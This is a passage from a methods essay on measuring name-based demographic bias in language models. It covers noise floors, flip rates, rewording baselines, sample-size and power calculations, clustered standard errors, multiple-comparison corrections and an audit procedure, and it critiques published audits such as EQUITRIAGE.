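The results of *EQUITRIAGE* appear very different from those of the pain audit. Young and Matthews used records from a Boston hospital to create 9,346 pairs of emergency patients. The patients in each pair had the same age, complaint, vital signs and medications, but differed in sex and in an invented first name. Five models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels at temperature zero, and the levels differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model.

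Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute a flip rate below 5% to chance, and concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender. They also sent Gemini 3 Flash the same 500 patient cases twice with nothing changed. Two of the 499 usable pairs differed, which gives a noise floor of 0.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.05% to 1.4%.

Even a noise rate of 1.4% would produce only about 130 flips in 9,346 pairs, so noise on that scale cannot explain Gemini's 1,098 flips. However, the repeat test ran through OpenRouter, while the main test ran through Ollama Cloud, which might have been noisier.

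Another part of the audit largely fills this gap, although *EQUITRIAGE* presents it as a remedy for bias. In the "blind" condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from both patients' descriptions. The remaining text should be identical within each pair, so comparing the two answers amounts to a repeat test on the service used for the main test. Gemini's flip rate in this condition was 0.5%. The previous section mentioned this figure as a limit on the effect of gender, but it is better read as a measure of noise, because the blind prompts did not contain the patient's gender.

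The blind condition provides a rough noise floor for the other four models too. The signed difference in the table is derived from the flip rates and ratios that *EQUITRIAGE* reports. A positive value means that the model more often gave the woman the less urgent rating.

| Model | Flip rate, man and woman | Flip rate, blind | Flips against women per flip against men (95% interval) | Signed difference, in points |
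|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.52) | +1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27) | +0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 (1.90 to 2.44) | +4.4 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 (0.82 to 1.03) | −0.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 (0.87 to 0.98) | −1.8 |

Three of the five models exceeded the 5% threshold even when the two prompts were the same, so exceeding it is not evidence of sensitivity to gender. Testing for that sensitivity requires measuring how much each model's outputs vary when the prompt stays the same.

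When DeepSeek rated a man and a woman differently, the difference went against the woman about 765 times and against the man 356 times. Noise would have divided these flips almost evenly, so DeepSeek has the clearest bias of the five models, even though noise may account for most of its flips. Its flip rate alone would not have revealed the bias, because its rating changed just as often between two identical patients whose gender was not given. The imbalance was greatest for chest pain, with 91 flips against women and ten against men. Young and Matthews had predicted before the test that chest pain would show one of the largest disparities.

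Nearly all of Gemini's flips, by contrast, must come from the change of name and sex. The change affects many of its ratings, but some flips favour men and others favour women. Most of them cancel out, leaving a signed difference less than half as large as DeepSeek's.

The evidence for the other three models is less clear. GPT-4.1 Nano flipped about twice as often as in the blind condition, which suggests some sensitivity to the change but no clear direction. Mistral's results are what noise alone would produce. Nemotron shows a small imbalance against men, but its noise floor is hard to estimate. Removing the age made the case vaguer, and the model's answers differed more often between blind prompts than between full ones. If the runs were independent, the floor for the full prompts could be anything up to about 44%, because a real difference between the patients can only raise the flip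 rate above the average floor. Repeating the full prompts would resolve the uncertainty for all four models and would take a few hundred requests per model.

### Claims about remedies

The missing repeat tests also affect *EQUITRIAGE*'s conclusions about reducing bias. When Young and Matthews asked the models to reason step by step, the flip rate rose in four of the five, from 12.0% to 57.5% for DeepSeek and from 12.7% to 46.9% for Mistral. They conclude that reasoning increased the models' sensitivity to gender. But a long answer is less repeatable than a short one, and they did not repeat any prompts in this condition. Mistral's flips were almost evenly divided, with 1.04 against women for every one against men, so more noise could explain the whole increase for that model.

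With reasoning, DeepSeek's signed difference against women almost doubled, from 4.4 to 8.6 points, even though the ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 2.15 to 1.35. The ratio moved closer to one because reasoning added many flips in both directions. The signed difference better measures how the model treats the two groups.

*EQUITRIAGE* also attributes part of DeepSeek's bias to the patient's age, because the ratio was 1.25 with only the name and sex removed and 1.00 with the age removed as well. But the 1.25 comes from comparing each original patient with the stripped version, while the 1.00 comes from comparing two identical texts, so it should be close to one whatever the model's biases. The drop therefore does not show that age was responsible.

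### Stable totals with unstable cases

DeepSeek's results show that an overall difference can be reliable even when individual verdicts are not. Bellibatlu and colleagues' objection to the repeat test in Omar and colleagues' 2025 medical audit rests on the same distinction. That test found no significant difference between five repetitions of 100 cases. The audit, according to *EQUITRIAGE*, collected 1.7 million answers from nine models about 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, under 32 demographic variations.

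Suppose a model always gives the same answer in 60 of 100 cases and has a 50% chance of answering yes in each of the other 40. Two runs will disagree on about 20 cases, but their total yes answers will typically differ by only four or five, because most of the changes cancel out.

A test for differences between the repetitions would almost never detect this instability. It checks whether the underlying rate of yes answers differs between repetitions, and that rate is the same in all of them because the prompts and the model are the same. Even if the model answered yes or no at random with equal probability in all 100 cases, the test would report no significant difference at least 95% of the time.

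The stable totals in Omar and colleagues' repeat test support comparisons of how often a model recommends something for each group, provided that the comparisons cover many cases. They do not support conclusions about a single patient whose recommendation changed with the label. To justify such conclusions, Omar and colleagues would have had to compare the same answers case by case across repetitions.

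### Rewording as a second baseline

A repeat test shows how often the verdict changes when the text stays the same. Changing a name also changes the text, and when a model is close to a tie, any edit may change its verdict. To measure the effect of edits in general, the researcher with the broken-promise case can keep the name Greg and reword the story. "He leaves in September" might become "In September he moves out". The flip rate between the two wordings is a second baseline. On a deterministic server, the noise floor is zero, but the rewording baseline may be well above it.

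A name-swap flip rate above the noise floor suggests that changing the text affected the verdict. If the rate is also clearly above the rewording baseline, the name probably matters more than an arbitrary change of similar size. If it is about equal to the rewording baseline, the flips may have nothing to do with race or sex. But a rate equal to either baseline does not rule out an effect, because the name swaps may flip more verdicts in one direction than the other.

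Replacing a name with another from the same group is a closer control than rewording the story, because it changes the same part of the text as a demographic swap. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews replaced names with others of the same sex and race, and DeepSeek's urgency rating changed in 9.9% of cases, compared with 12.0% when sex changed too. The rates were similar, but the direction of the changes differed. Changes after same-sex replacements were split almost evenly, at 1.02 to one, while those after a change of sex went against women by 2.15 to one.

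Changing the name to another of the same sex flipped 18.5% of Gemini's ratings, while changing both name and sex flipped 11.7%. Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and sex reinforce each other and make the rating steadier. A simpler explanation may be that the comparison also changed the service, because the original answers came from Ollama Cloud and the new ones from OpenRouter. Two other Gemini tests made the same switch and had similar flip rates, 19.2% and 18.0%. DeepSeek stayed on one service and shows no such jump. Young and Matthews could check this with data they already have by comparing the OpenRouter answers from the repeat test with the original answers for the same 500 patients.

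A single unusual name can also produce what looks like a group difference. In the pain audit, Young and Matthews used two names for the White man, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On average, gemma3 rated the other seven groups' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's. For Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model rates a White man's pain lower than anyone else's. The difference between the two names is small, and Young and Matthews did not test whether it could be due to chance.

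A rewording test can go wrong in the same way as the test it is meant to check. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants under one version. This happened because, in this smaller test, they had assigned Black names to weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. When they compared the same applications under both wordings, the new wording changed the racial difference by only 0.01 points. Rewording can also change individual scores without changing the difference between groups, so that difference has to be checked separately.

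The order of applicants is another incidental feature. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic difference on the same scale, though the estimates are too uncertain to tell which effect is larger. A researcher who always listed Greg before Jamal would find an advantage for Greg that came from the order rather than his name.

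### When the cue is more than a name

Researchers most need a rewording baseline when they signal race through the way a person writes. Tonneau and colleagues compared four kinds of cue in requests for health, salary and legal advice: names, stated identities, earlier conversations with the model, and African American English. They used 14.8 million prompts, and the right answer never depended on the user's race or sex.

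Different cues for the same group often gave contradictory results. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice, at least one cue indicated an advantage for Black users and another a disadvantage, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. A researcher using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial difference 32.4% of the time.

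Tonneau and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 with three seeds each, but GPT-5.2 with only one, because OpenAI's service did not support seeds for it. Independent noise should still have little effect on the average for a cue, because each cue covers at least 4,440 prompts for each kind of advice. For a yes-or-no answer, noise in single runs would typically change the difference between two groups by about one percentage point at most, and by much less for the name lists, which cover close to a million prompts.

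A difference that remains after averaging may not be a response to race. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American English that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. It may have been responding to the grammar or to the simpler sentences. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations, while the model's inference about the user's race predicted them in seven.

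The explanation makes little difference to the advice received by people who write in that dialect, but it affects what a researcher can claim and how a developer might fix the problem. Testing rewordings in standard English, with similar sentence lengths and reading levels, would help show how much of the change comes simply from rewording the request.

### Moral verdicts about men and women

In tests of moral judgment, the direction of the flips can provide evidence even without a matching noise floor. When Sharma and colleagues tested Qwen-32B on Reddit disputes, 5,474 flips favoured women and 3,116 went against them. If these flips were independent noise, about 4,295 would favour women, with a standard deviation of about 46. The actual number is about 25 standard deviations higher. The comparisons are not fully independent, because each of the 11,270 posts contributed about four, but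 treating every four as a single observation would still leave the excess at more than 12 standard deviations.

Run-to-run noise therefore cannot explain the overall tilt toward women, but the rewriting of the posts might. A language model rewrote them to change the gender, and it may also have changed the story in ways that made women more sympathetic. Repeating the verdicts would not reveal this, because every repeat would use the same rewritten story. Having the model rewrite posts without changing anyone's gender would show how often rewording alone flips a verdict, and comparing rewritten versions by hand could show whether the tone changed with the gender.

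The number of verdicts that really depend on gender is harder to estimate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran similar disputes three times each, and the verdicts were not unanimous in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. When one run differs from the other two, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so these rates correspond to noise floors of roughly 2.6% and 9%. Neither noise floor can be subtracted from Qwen-32B's flip rate of 19.1%, because they come from other models and a different set of permitted verdicts.

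## How many runs, cases and names a test needs

Researchers often choose the size of a test based on the resources they have. Young and Matthews ran each prompt five times on their six drafted cases because that was as many as their hardware could handle. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, a protocol for studying which brands language models recommend, found that earlier studies had used 5 to 40 runs per prompt, chosen by budget or intuition. With a short calculation beforehand, these researchers could have worked out what size of difference they could detect. The calculation requires estimates of the noise and of how much a name's effect varies from case to case and from name to name within a group.

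### One case and two names

Suppose the researcher cares only about the broken promise and only about the names Greg and Jamal. She runs each prompt $n$ times and compares the two shares of *blame*. She wants 80% power, which means that if a difference of a given size exists, her test will find it four times in five. With the usual 5% significance level, she needs

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

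runs for each name. Here $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of *blame* for Greg and Jamal. A difference counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and the extra 0.84 provides the 80% power.

If *blame* has a probability of 50% for Greg and 60% for Jamal, she needs about 385 runs per name. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs, so a 5-point gap takes about 1,560 per name and a 2-point gap about 9,800. The 15-point gap in the unpaid-rent case takes only about 105, partly because verdicts vary less from run to run when their probability is closer to 0% or 100%.

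The formula also gives the smallest true difference that a test with a given number of runs would usually find (the minimum detectable difference). When the verdict rate is near 50%, this is about 20 points with 100 runs per name and over 50 points with ten.

Andrey Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, used larger numbers to test whether an opponent's name changes how a model plays poker. He gave Llama 3.1 8B a weak hand in a two-player game, told it nothing about the opponent except a name, and recorded whether it folded, called or raised. He ran the prompt 400 times for each name and 1,000 times with no name. If the model raises about half the time, the difference between a name and the no-name baseline has a standard error of

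$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{400} + \frac{0.25}{1000}} \approx 0.030$$

The 95% error bar therefore extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, and the minimum detectable difference is about 8 points.

Seryakov began with one male and one female name, found a significant difference and concluded that the model was sexist. He then tried five names of each sex, and the pattern disappeared. The model played more aggressively against Charlotte and much less aggressively against Emma. His 400 runs per name measured the model's reaction to the first two names quite well, but two names were too few to show how it treated men and women.

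When Seryakov raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, different names stood out, and some effects changed direction. He concludes that the bias depends on temperature. He may be right, but chance could explain part of the change. If a name really shifts the rate of raising by 6 points, a test of this size will detect it only about half the time, so two repetitions at the same temperature would also produce different lists of names. To show that temperature changed a name's effect, he would have to compare the name's effects at the two temperatures directly, and the minimum detectable difference for that comparison is about 12 points.

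### From one case to many

A claim about moral disputes in general requires more than one dispute. Suppose the researcher has $J$ cases and runs each one $R$ times per name. In each case she subtracts Greg's share of *blame* from Jamal's, and then she averages these differences. The variance of the average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\,\overline{p(1-p)}}{J R}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the name's true effect between cases, and $\overline{p(1-p)}$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the cases and both names. Twice that average is the noise floor, so the second term is the floor divided by the number of pairs of answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general version for comparing two models on the same questions. Here the two names take the place of the two models.

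The table assumes that $\tau$ is 0.10 and that the average of $p(1-p)$ is also 0.10, which corresponds to a noise floor of 20%. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Cases | Runs per name | Answers in total | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 6.5 | 18 |
| 50 | 5 | 500 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 250 | 1 | 500 | 2.9 | 8 |
| 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 2.0 | 6 |
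| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.4 | 4 |

For the same number of answers, more cases always give a smaller standard error than more runs. The advantage is slight at 500 answers and larger at 2,000. With 50 cases, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 1.4 points.

Repetition can still be the better buy, because good cases cost more than answers. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 answers from commercial services, or about 0.04 cents each. Writing a realistic dispute and checking that it reads naturally with either name costs far more. If each case costs as much as $c$ answers, the most economical number of runs per name is

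$$R = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{\tau^2}}$$

If a case costs as much as 100 answers, the values above give about 32 runs per name. A researcher who can take thousands of disputes from a public forum should use one or two runs per name, while a researcher with 50 cases from a clinician should use many.

Repeating runs reduces variance more in a name-substitution test than in an ordinary evaluation. Miller gives the example of one model's average score on questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but more runs can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. A name-substitution test uses the same case for both names, so the difficulty of the case cancels out and only variation in the name's effect remains. With the values in the table,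 repetition could remove up to 95% of the variance.

A comparison of two models falls between these extremes. In Miller's example with 198 questions, raising the number of runs from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Both figures are slightly too high because he uses 1/9 instead of 1/12 for the variance of the difference between the two models' scores. With the correct variance, his formula gives 12.9 and 6.8.

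The term $\tau^2/J$ is needed only if the researcher wants to generalise beyond her cases. An employer who always asks applicants the same 50 questions may want to know only about those 50. Without the term, the standard error with five runs per name is 2.8 points instead of 3.2, and it approaches zero as the number of runs grows.

*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the American standards agency, distinguishes a language model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. The report also describes a statistical model that splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, but they answered individual problems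 more consistently in the set about small tables of data than in the set about whether arguments were valid. Extra runs would therefore be more useful for the problems about arguments, and extra questions for the problems about tables.

### Why 1,000 runs of one prompt are not 1,000 cases

Suppose the researcher can afford 1,000 answers per name. If her software treats every pair of answers as independent, it will report a standard error of about 1.4 points however she divides them between cases. The correct standard error for a claim about disputes in general is very different:

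| Cases | Runs per name | Standard error reported | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

All runs of a prompt share the peculiarities of its case. If Jamal's name matters more than usual when a landlady has lost three months' rent, it matters more in all 1,000 runs. The extra runs measure the effect in this dispute very precisely but give no information about other disputes.

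The remedy is to average the runs within each case first, so that each case contributes one difference, $D_j$. The standard error then comes from the scatter of these differences:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{J(J-1)} \sum_{j} (D_j - \bar D)^2}$$

This includes both the noise and the variation between cases, so the researcher does not have to estimate them separately once she has her results.

Cases can also be related to each other. If she writes ten versions of the broken promise with different rents and months, they share a plot and will tend to err in the same direction. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group of related cases before squaring them:

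$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{J} \sqrt{\sum_{c} \Big( \sum_{j \in c} (D_j - \bar D) \Big)^2}$$

Clustering the standard error by groups of related cases makes it much larger if the cases in each group always deviate in the same direction, but changes it little if they are independent. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, at 1.34 points against 0.44. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.62 against 0.86. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.46.

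A threefold increase means that the DROP questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. Miller measured this increase on different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes a programming library for such calculations, instead attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question. The increase from repeated runs depends on $\tau$, the noise and the number of runs, and in the table above it ranges from none to sevenfold.

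Young and Matthews audited models with six drafted cases, and their results were less certain when they accounted for clustering by case. Each comparison between two patients used 30 or 60 pairs of answers. When they treated the pairs as separate observations, the minimum detectable difference in recommendations of strong opioids was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of cue. With the case as the unit of analysis, the 95% intervals extended as far as 25 points in one direction and 20 in the other.

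The UK's AI Security Institute has built a statistical framework called HiBayES for data like this, with runs nested within questions and questions within subjects. It can estimate the variation at every level at the same time, but like NIST's method, it relies on more assumptions than an average over cases.

### How many runs are enough to single out a case

The number of runs that makes an average reliable is not the number that makes each case reliable. Żatuchin originally recommended fixed numbers of runs, with reliability rising from 0.58 at five to 0.81 at fifteen. He has since withdrawn them, because the figures behind them matched the output of a program that had generated synthetic data. His replacement is a pilot and a formula. If $V$ is the true variance between prompts and $E$ is the variance between runs of one prompt, the reliability of an average over $n$ runs is

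$$G = \frac{V}{V + E/n}$$

and a reliability of 0.80 requires $n = 4E/V$.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the questions. For 250 distinct questions about brands, one or two runs were enough. For five versions of a single question about gifts, five runs had a reliability of only 0.27 (95% interval 0 to 0.52). By the formula, those would need about 54 runs, though the interval is consistent with any number from about 18 upward. The protocol is part of a commercial product from Żatuchin's company, and all the data he reanalysed came from his own group's studies.

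The five versions of one question are closer to a name-substitution test, in which the prompts differ very little. In that test, $V$ is $\tau^2$, or 0.01 in the example above, and $E$ is the noise in a difference between two answers, or 0.20. To find which of her disputes show an unusually large name effect, the researcher would need about 80 runs per name in every case. A list of the "most biased" cases based on three runs of each prompt would therefore be mostly the result of chance.

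### A limit that more runs cannot remove

If each group has only a few names, the peculiarities of those names remain in the average no matter how many cases the researcher adds. With $K$ names in each group, and a standard deviation of $\nu$ between the effects of names within a group, the variance gains a third term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{2\,\overline{p(1-p)}}{J R} + \frac{2\nu^2}{K}$$

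Suppose names within a group typically differ from their group's average by 3 percentage points. With one name per group, this term alone gives a standard error of 4.2 points and a minimum detectable difference of about 12, even with unlimited cases and runs. To detect a group difference of 5 points with one run per name in each case, the researcher would need:

| Names per group | Cases |
|---|---|
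| 5 | no number is enough |
| 10 | about 1,520 |
| 20 | about 920 |
| 40 | about 770 |
| unlimited | about 660 |

The figure of 3 points is only an illustration, and a researcher who uses one name per group cannot measure the real value. Her error bar will therefore be too narrow, and she will not be able to tell this from her results. Seryakov's first poker test had this problem, since Charlotte and Emma, both girls' names, turned out to have opposite effects.

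A test can use more names without collecting more answers. For the 50 Q-Pain cases, Young and Matthews had ten first names for each combination of race and sex. They split the cases into five sets of ten and assigned each group's ten names to the cases in the same order in every set, one name per case. Each comparison was still between two names on the same case, but each group's average rested on ten names instead of one. With this arrangement, researchers cannot tell whether an odd result came from the name or the case, but that matters little if the aim is to compare groups.

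### Spreading the budget over wordings

A researcher can also either hold the wording of the question fixed or vary it. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) measured how this choice affects a test with a fixed budget. They gave eight models 200 statements of stereotypes using 401 prompt templates, which differed in the task, the role given to the model, the perspective, the emotional tone and the wording. From the resulting 641,600 answers, they drew 10,000 sets of small simulated audits, each with 200 answers per model, and compared each audit's bias score with the average over 360 of the templates.

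| How the audit used its 200 answers | Average error, in points | Pairs of models ranked in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 statements with one template | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Statements and templates drawn at random | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Spread evenly over 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Nearly all the improvement came from using many templates. Spreading them evenly across the conditions was barely better than drawing them at random, and it gave a slightly worse ranking of the models.

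The error of 10.63 points is only partly due to wording, because an audit with one template also has only one task, role and tone. In a separate test, Gan and colleagues changed only the phrasing. They asked eight models about 40 statements at temperature zero, and the answer changed in 10.5% of cases across three equivalent phrasings, compared with 6.3% across three identical requests. Ordinary repetition would therefore produce more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording, but repeating one phrasing would not reveal the rest.

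Their score also measures how often a model endorses stereotypes, whereas a name-substitution test measures the difference between results for two names. A wording that makes the model harsher toward everyone changes their score, but its effect cancels out in a comparison of the two names. This happened when Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions. Spreading a name test over several wordings will therefore usually help less than the table suggests, but it takes almost no extra work. The researcher can give different cases different wordings, as long as both names in a pair get the same one. An audit of a product that always uses one fixed prompt should use that prompt instead.

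### Reducing noise without adding cases

Using the same seed for both names can remove some of the noise from the difference between their answers. When the name has little effect, the variance of the difference between two single answers almost equals their flip rate, so a shared seed that halves the flip rate also roughly halves the variance.

In Young and Matthews's first study, with stated identities, sharing seeds worked well on some local models. Besides the large reduction for gemma3, the flip rate for opioid decisions fell from 18.8% with different seeds to 7.6% with shared ones for ministral-3 14B, and from 6.4% to 1.0% for qwen3 14B. Sharing seeds helped less in the larger study. The typical flip rate with a shared seed was 89% of the rate with different seeds, and 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted seeds showed no benefit, including all those with reasoning on or at high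 effort. The typical figure was 93% for the two models that did not use a seed at all. Sharing seeds could not have helped those two, so the typical gain elsewhere is hard to distinguish from none.

A shared seed does no harm as long as the researcher analyses the paired differences and measures any noise floor the same way. But she should plan for the full noise unless a pilot shows that pairing reduces it on her model.

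Majority voting is a poorer use of repeated runs. Taking the majority of three runs lowered the noise floor of Bellibatlu and colleagues' main model only from 8.7% to 6.3%. Taking the majority of five gave a 39% reduction, with a 95% interval from 18% to 64%, and the reduction ranged from 8% to 47% among the four local models. Voting reduces noise quickly when the model leans strongly towards one answer, but hardly at all when it is evenly split.

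Averaging the same five answers would reduce the variance from run-to-run noise by 80%, because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Averaging would also leave the expected difference between the names unchanged, whereas a majority vote distorts it. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this distortion, and that a vote of five tests a different decision procedure from a single answer, but their protocol still takes a majority vote of repeated yes-or-no answers before comparing groups. There is no reason to prefer a vote to an average unless the product itself takes a vote.

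Lowering the temperature to save runs has a similar drawback. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At that temperature, a third of the variance in single answers comes from the choice of questions and two-thirds from sampling. At temperature zero, the sampling noise disappears, but every probability becomes either 0 or 1. This triples the variance between questions, so the total variance stays the same. The researcher gains no precision and can no longer reduce the variance with more runs.

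If the provider releases token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first, one request per prompt can replace repeated runs. In the example with 50 cases, 100 requests would give her a standard error of 1.4 points, the same as unlimited runs. She has to add up the probabilities of every token that could begin each verdict, such as "Blame" with and without a capital letter, and convert the probabilities if the product runs at a different temperature. Reasoning is now standard in the most capable commercial models, so this method is mainly useful for testing open models or simple classifiers.

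### Testing several groups at once

Young and Matthews compared each of seven identities with a White man. If identity has no effect and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in seven independent comparisons is 30%.

Holm's procedure limits the chance of even one false alarm. The researcher sorts the seven p-values from smallest to largest. She compares the smallest with 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next with 0.05/6, and so on. She stops at the first p-value above its threshold and reports only the ones before it as findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. With $m$ comparisons, she finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.05 \times k/m$, and reports the $k$ smallest as findings. This procedure is less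 strict than Holm's when many effects are real, because each additional small p-value relaxes the threshold for the others.

Young and Matthews applied Holm's procedure to each family of seven comparisons and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 1,386. The smallest p-value to survive Holm's correction was about 0.0007 before adjustment. It would have passed the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only if about 20 of the p-values had been that small or smaller, and far fewer were.

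These corrections increase the number of cases a test needs. Meeting Holm's first threshold with seven comparisons takes 2.69 standard errors instead of 1.96, which requires about 59% more cases for the same power. With very few cases, meeting the threshold can be impossible. Young and Matthews's test reverses the signs of the case differences in every possible combination. Six cases have only 64 combinations, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031, and no result from their six drafted cases could have survived the correction. Seven comparisons need at least nine cases. Almost half of the 1,386 comparisons came from the six cases, which increased the number of tests with little chance of producing a finding.

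The comparisons in a family are also correlated, because they all use the same reference answers. If each group has the same number of answers and the same noise, any two differences have a correlation of 0.5. When the White man gets unusually many opioids by chance, all seven other patients appear to get too few.

For two models tested with names, all seven differences in strong-opioid recommendations were negative. If the eight groups were equal and the comparisons independent, the probability of seven results with the same sign would be 2/128, or 1.6%, which would look like strong evidence of a difference between the White man and the other groups. But every comparison uses the White man as its reference, so all seven have the same sign whenever his result is the highest or lowest of the eight. If the groups are equal, the probability of that is 2/8, or 25%. Young and Matthews rightly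 did not count the agreement as evidence.

Holm's procedure remains valid with any correlation between the tests, but the seven findings are still correlated. Measuring the shared reference group more precisely reduces that correlation. For seven comparisons, the most efficient design gives the reference group about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as many answers as each other group. Seryakov similarly used 1,000 runs without a name and 400 with each name, which lowers the correlation between his comparisons to about 0.29, from 0.5 with equal groups. The reference group also needs several names, because extra runs for Greg Baker alone would only have given a more precise estimate of gemma3's slightly low ratings for him.

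### How a small pilot misleads

All these calculations need a noise floor, which a small pilot measures badly. Bellibatlu and colleagues wanted a future audit to produce an average of 25 flips if the demographic label had no effect, so they divided 25 by the floor to get the number of patients. Their first four cases gave a floor of 13.6%, which implied 184 patients, but all 16 cases gave 8.7%, which implied 289. For single decisions, the number of patients needed ranged from 140 for caution about controlled substances to 1,125 for intensive care.

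They note that 25 flips is an illustrative target and not a power calculation. It is also misleading for a researcher who wants to detect a difference of a particular size, because it requires more cases for a steadier model, even though less noise makes a given difference easier to detect. To find a difference of 5 points with one run per patient and a $\tau$ of 0.10, she needs about 460 cases if the floor is 13.6% and about 305 if it is 8.7%. The pilot that led to too few cases for 25 flips would therefore have led her to use more cases than she needed.

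The confidence intervals are wide, so they matter more than the estimates. With four cases, the interval for the floor was 6.3% to 20.9%, which means she would need anywhere from 230 to 690 cases. With 16 cases, the interval was 5.6% to 11.7%, which narrows the number needed to between about 205 and 400.

A pilot is even less useful for estimating $\tau$. With 16 cases, ten runs per name and the values used earlier, noise contributes twice as much as $\tau$ to the scatter of the case differences, and the uncertainty in that scatter is as large as $\tau^2$. However, the number of cases needed depends little on $\tau$ when each prompt runs only once. If $\tau$ were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the researcher would need 14% more cases with one run per name and 60% more with five. A design with many cases and few runs is therefore safer when she knows little about how much the name's effect varies between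 cases.

### A procedure

The order of the steps matters because a researcher who has seen her results can easily justify the analysis that favours them.

1. **Define the claim.** Choose the verdict, the groups and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Decide whether the claim covers only these cases and names or others like them.
2. **Run a pilot at the settings that the product uses.** Sixteen cases with ten runs for each of two names take 320 answers. Estimate the noise floor separately for each decision and each name, and check whether a shared seed lowers the flip rate.
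3. **Calculate the number of cases.** Use the upper end of the floor's confidence interval and the stricter threshold that the correction for multiple comparisons requires. If the number is out of reach, accept a larger minimum detectable difference and state it.
4. **Collect the names and wordings.** Use at least ten names per group, and more if the difference of interest is only a few points. Rotate them through the cases, and keep everything except the name the same within each pair.
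5. **Fix the analysis.** Record which comparisons form a family, which correction applies to them, and what happens to refusals and invalid answers.
6. **Collect the answers** with the names in random order, and save the time, the settings and the full text of each.
7. **Compare the groups with the case as the unit.** Average the runs within each case, subtract one name's rate from the other's, and calculate the standard error from the scatter between cases, with an allowance for names. With one run per name, McNemar's test can check the direction of the flips.
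8. **Report the signed difference and its interval** beside the minimum detectable difference, the numbers of cases, names and runs, and the flip rate with both noise floors. Claim that two groups receive equal treatment only if the interval lies within the margin from the first step.
9. **Test any striking case again with new answers.** A case that stands out among hundreds probably does so partly by luck, and the answers that drew attention to it cannot also confirm it. Near a 50% verdict rate, that takes about 385 new runs per name to detect a difference of 10 points.

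## How unannounced model changes undermine replication

Retesting a striking case works only if the same model produces the new answers. A researcher who uses a company's service sees only the model's name and its output, so the company can change the model behind that name, or the hardware and software that run it, without the researcher knowing. It can also stop offering the model. A change in the middle of a test can look like an effect of the name of the person in the prompt, and a change between a study and its replication can make it impossible to tell whether the original result was wrong.

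### What can change behind a name

An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a new version, while a snapshot is a dated version that the provider means to leave fixed. On OpenAI's service, for example, "gpt-4o" is an alias and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is a snapshot. When a provider moves an alias, requests that use it still succeed. A researcher can often discover the move, because providers usually announce new versions and some services return the exact version with each answer, but she has to save that information at the time.

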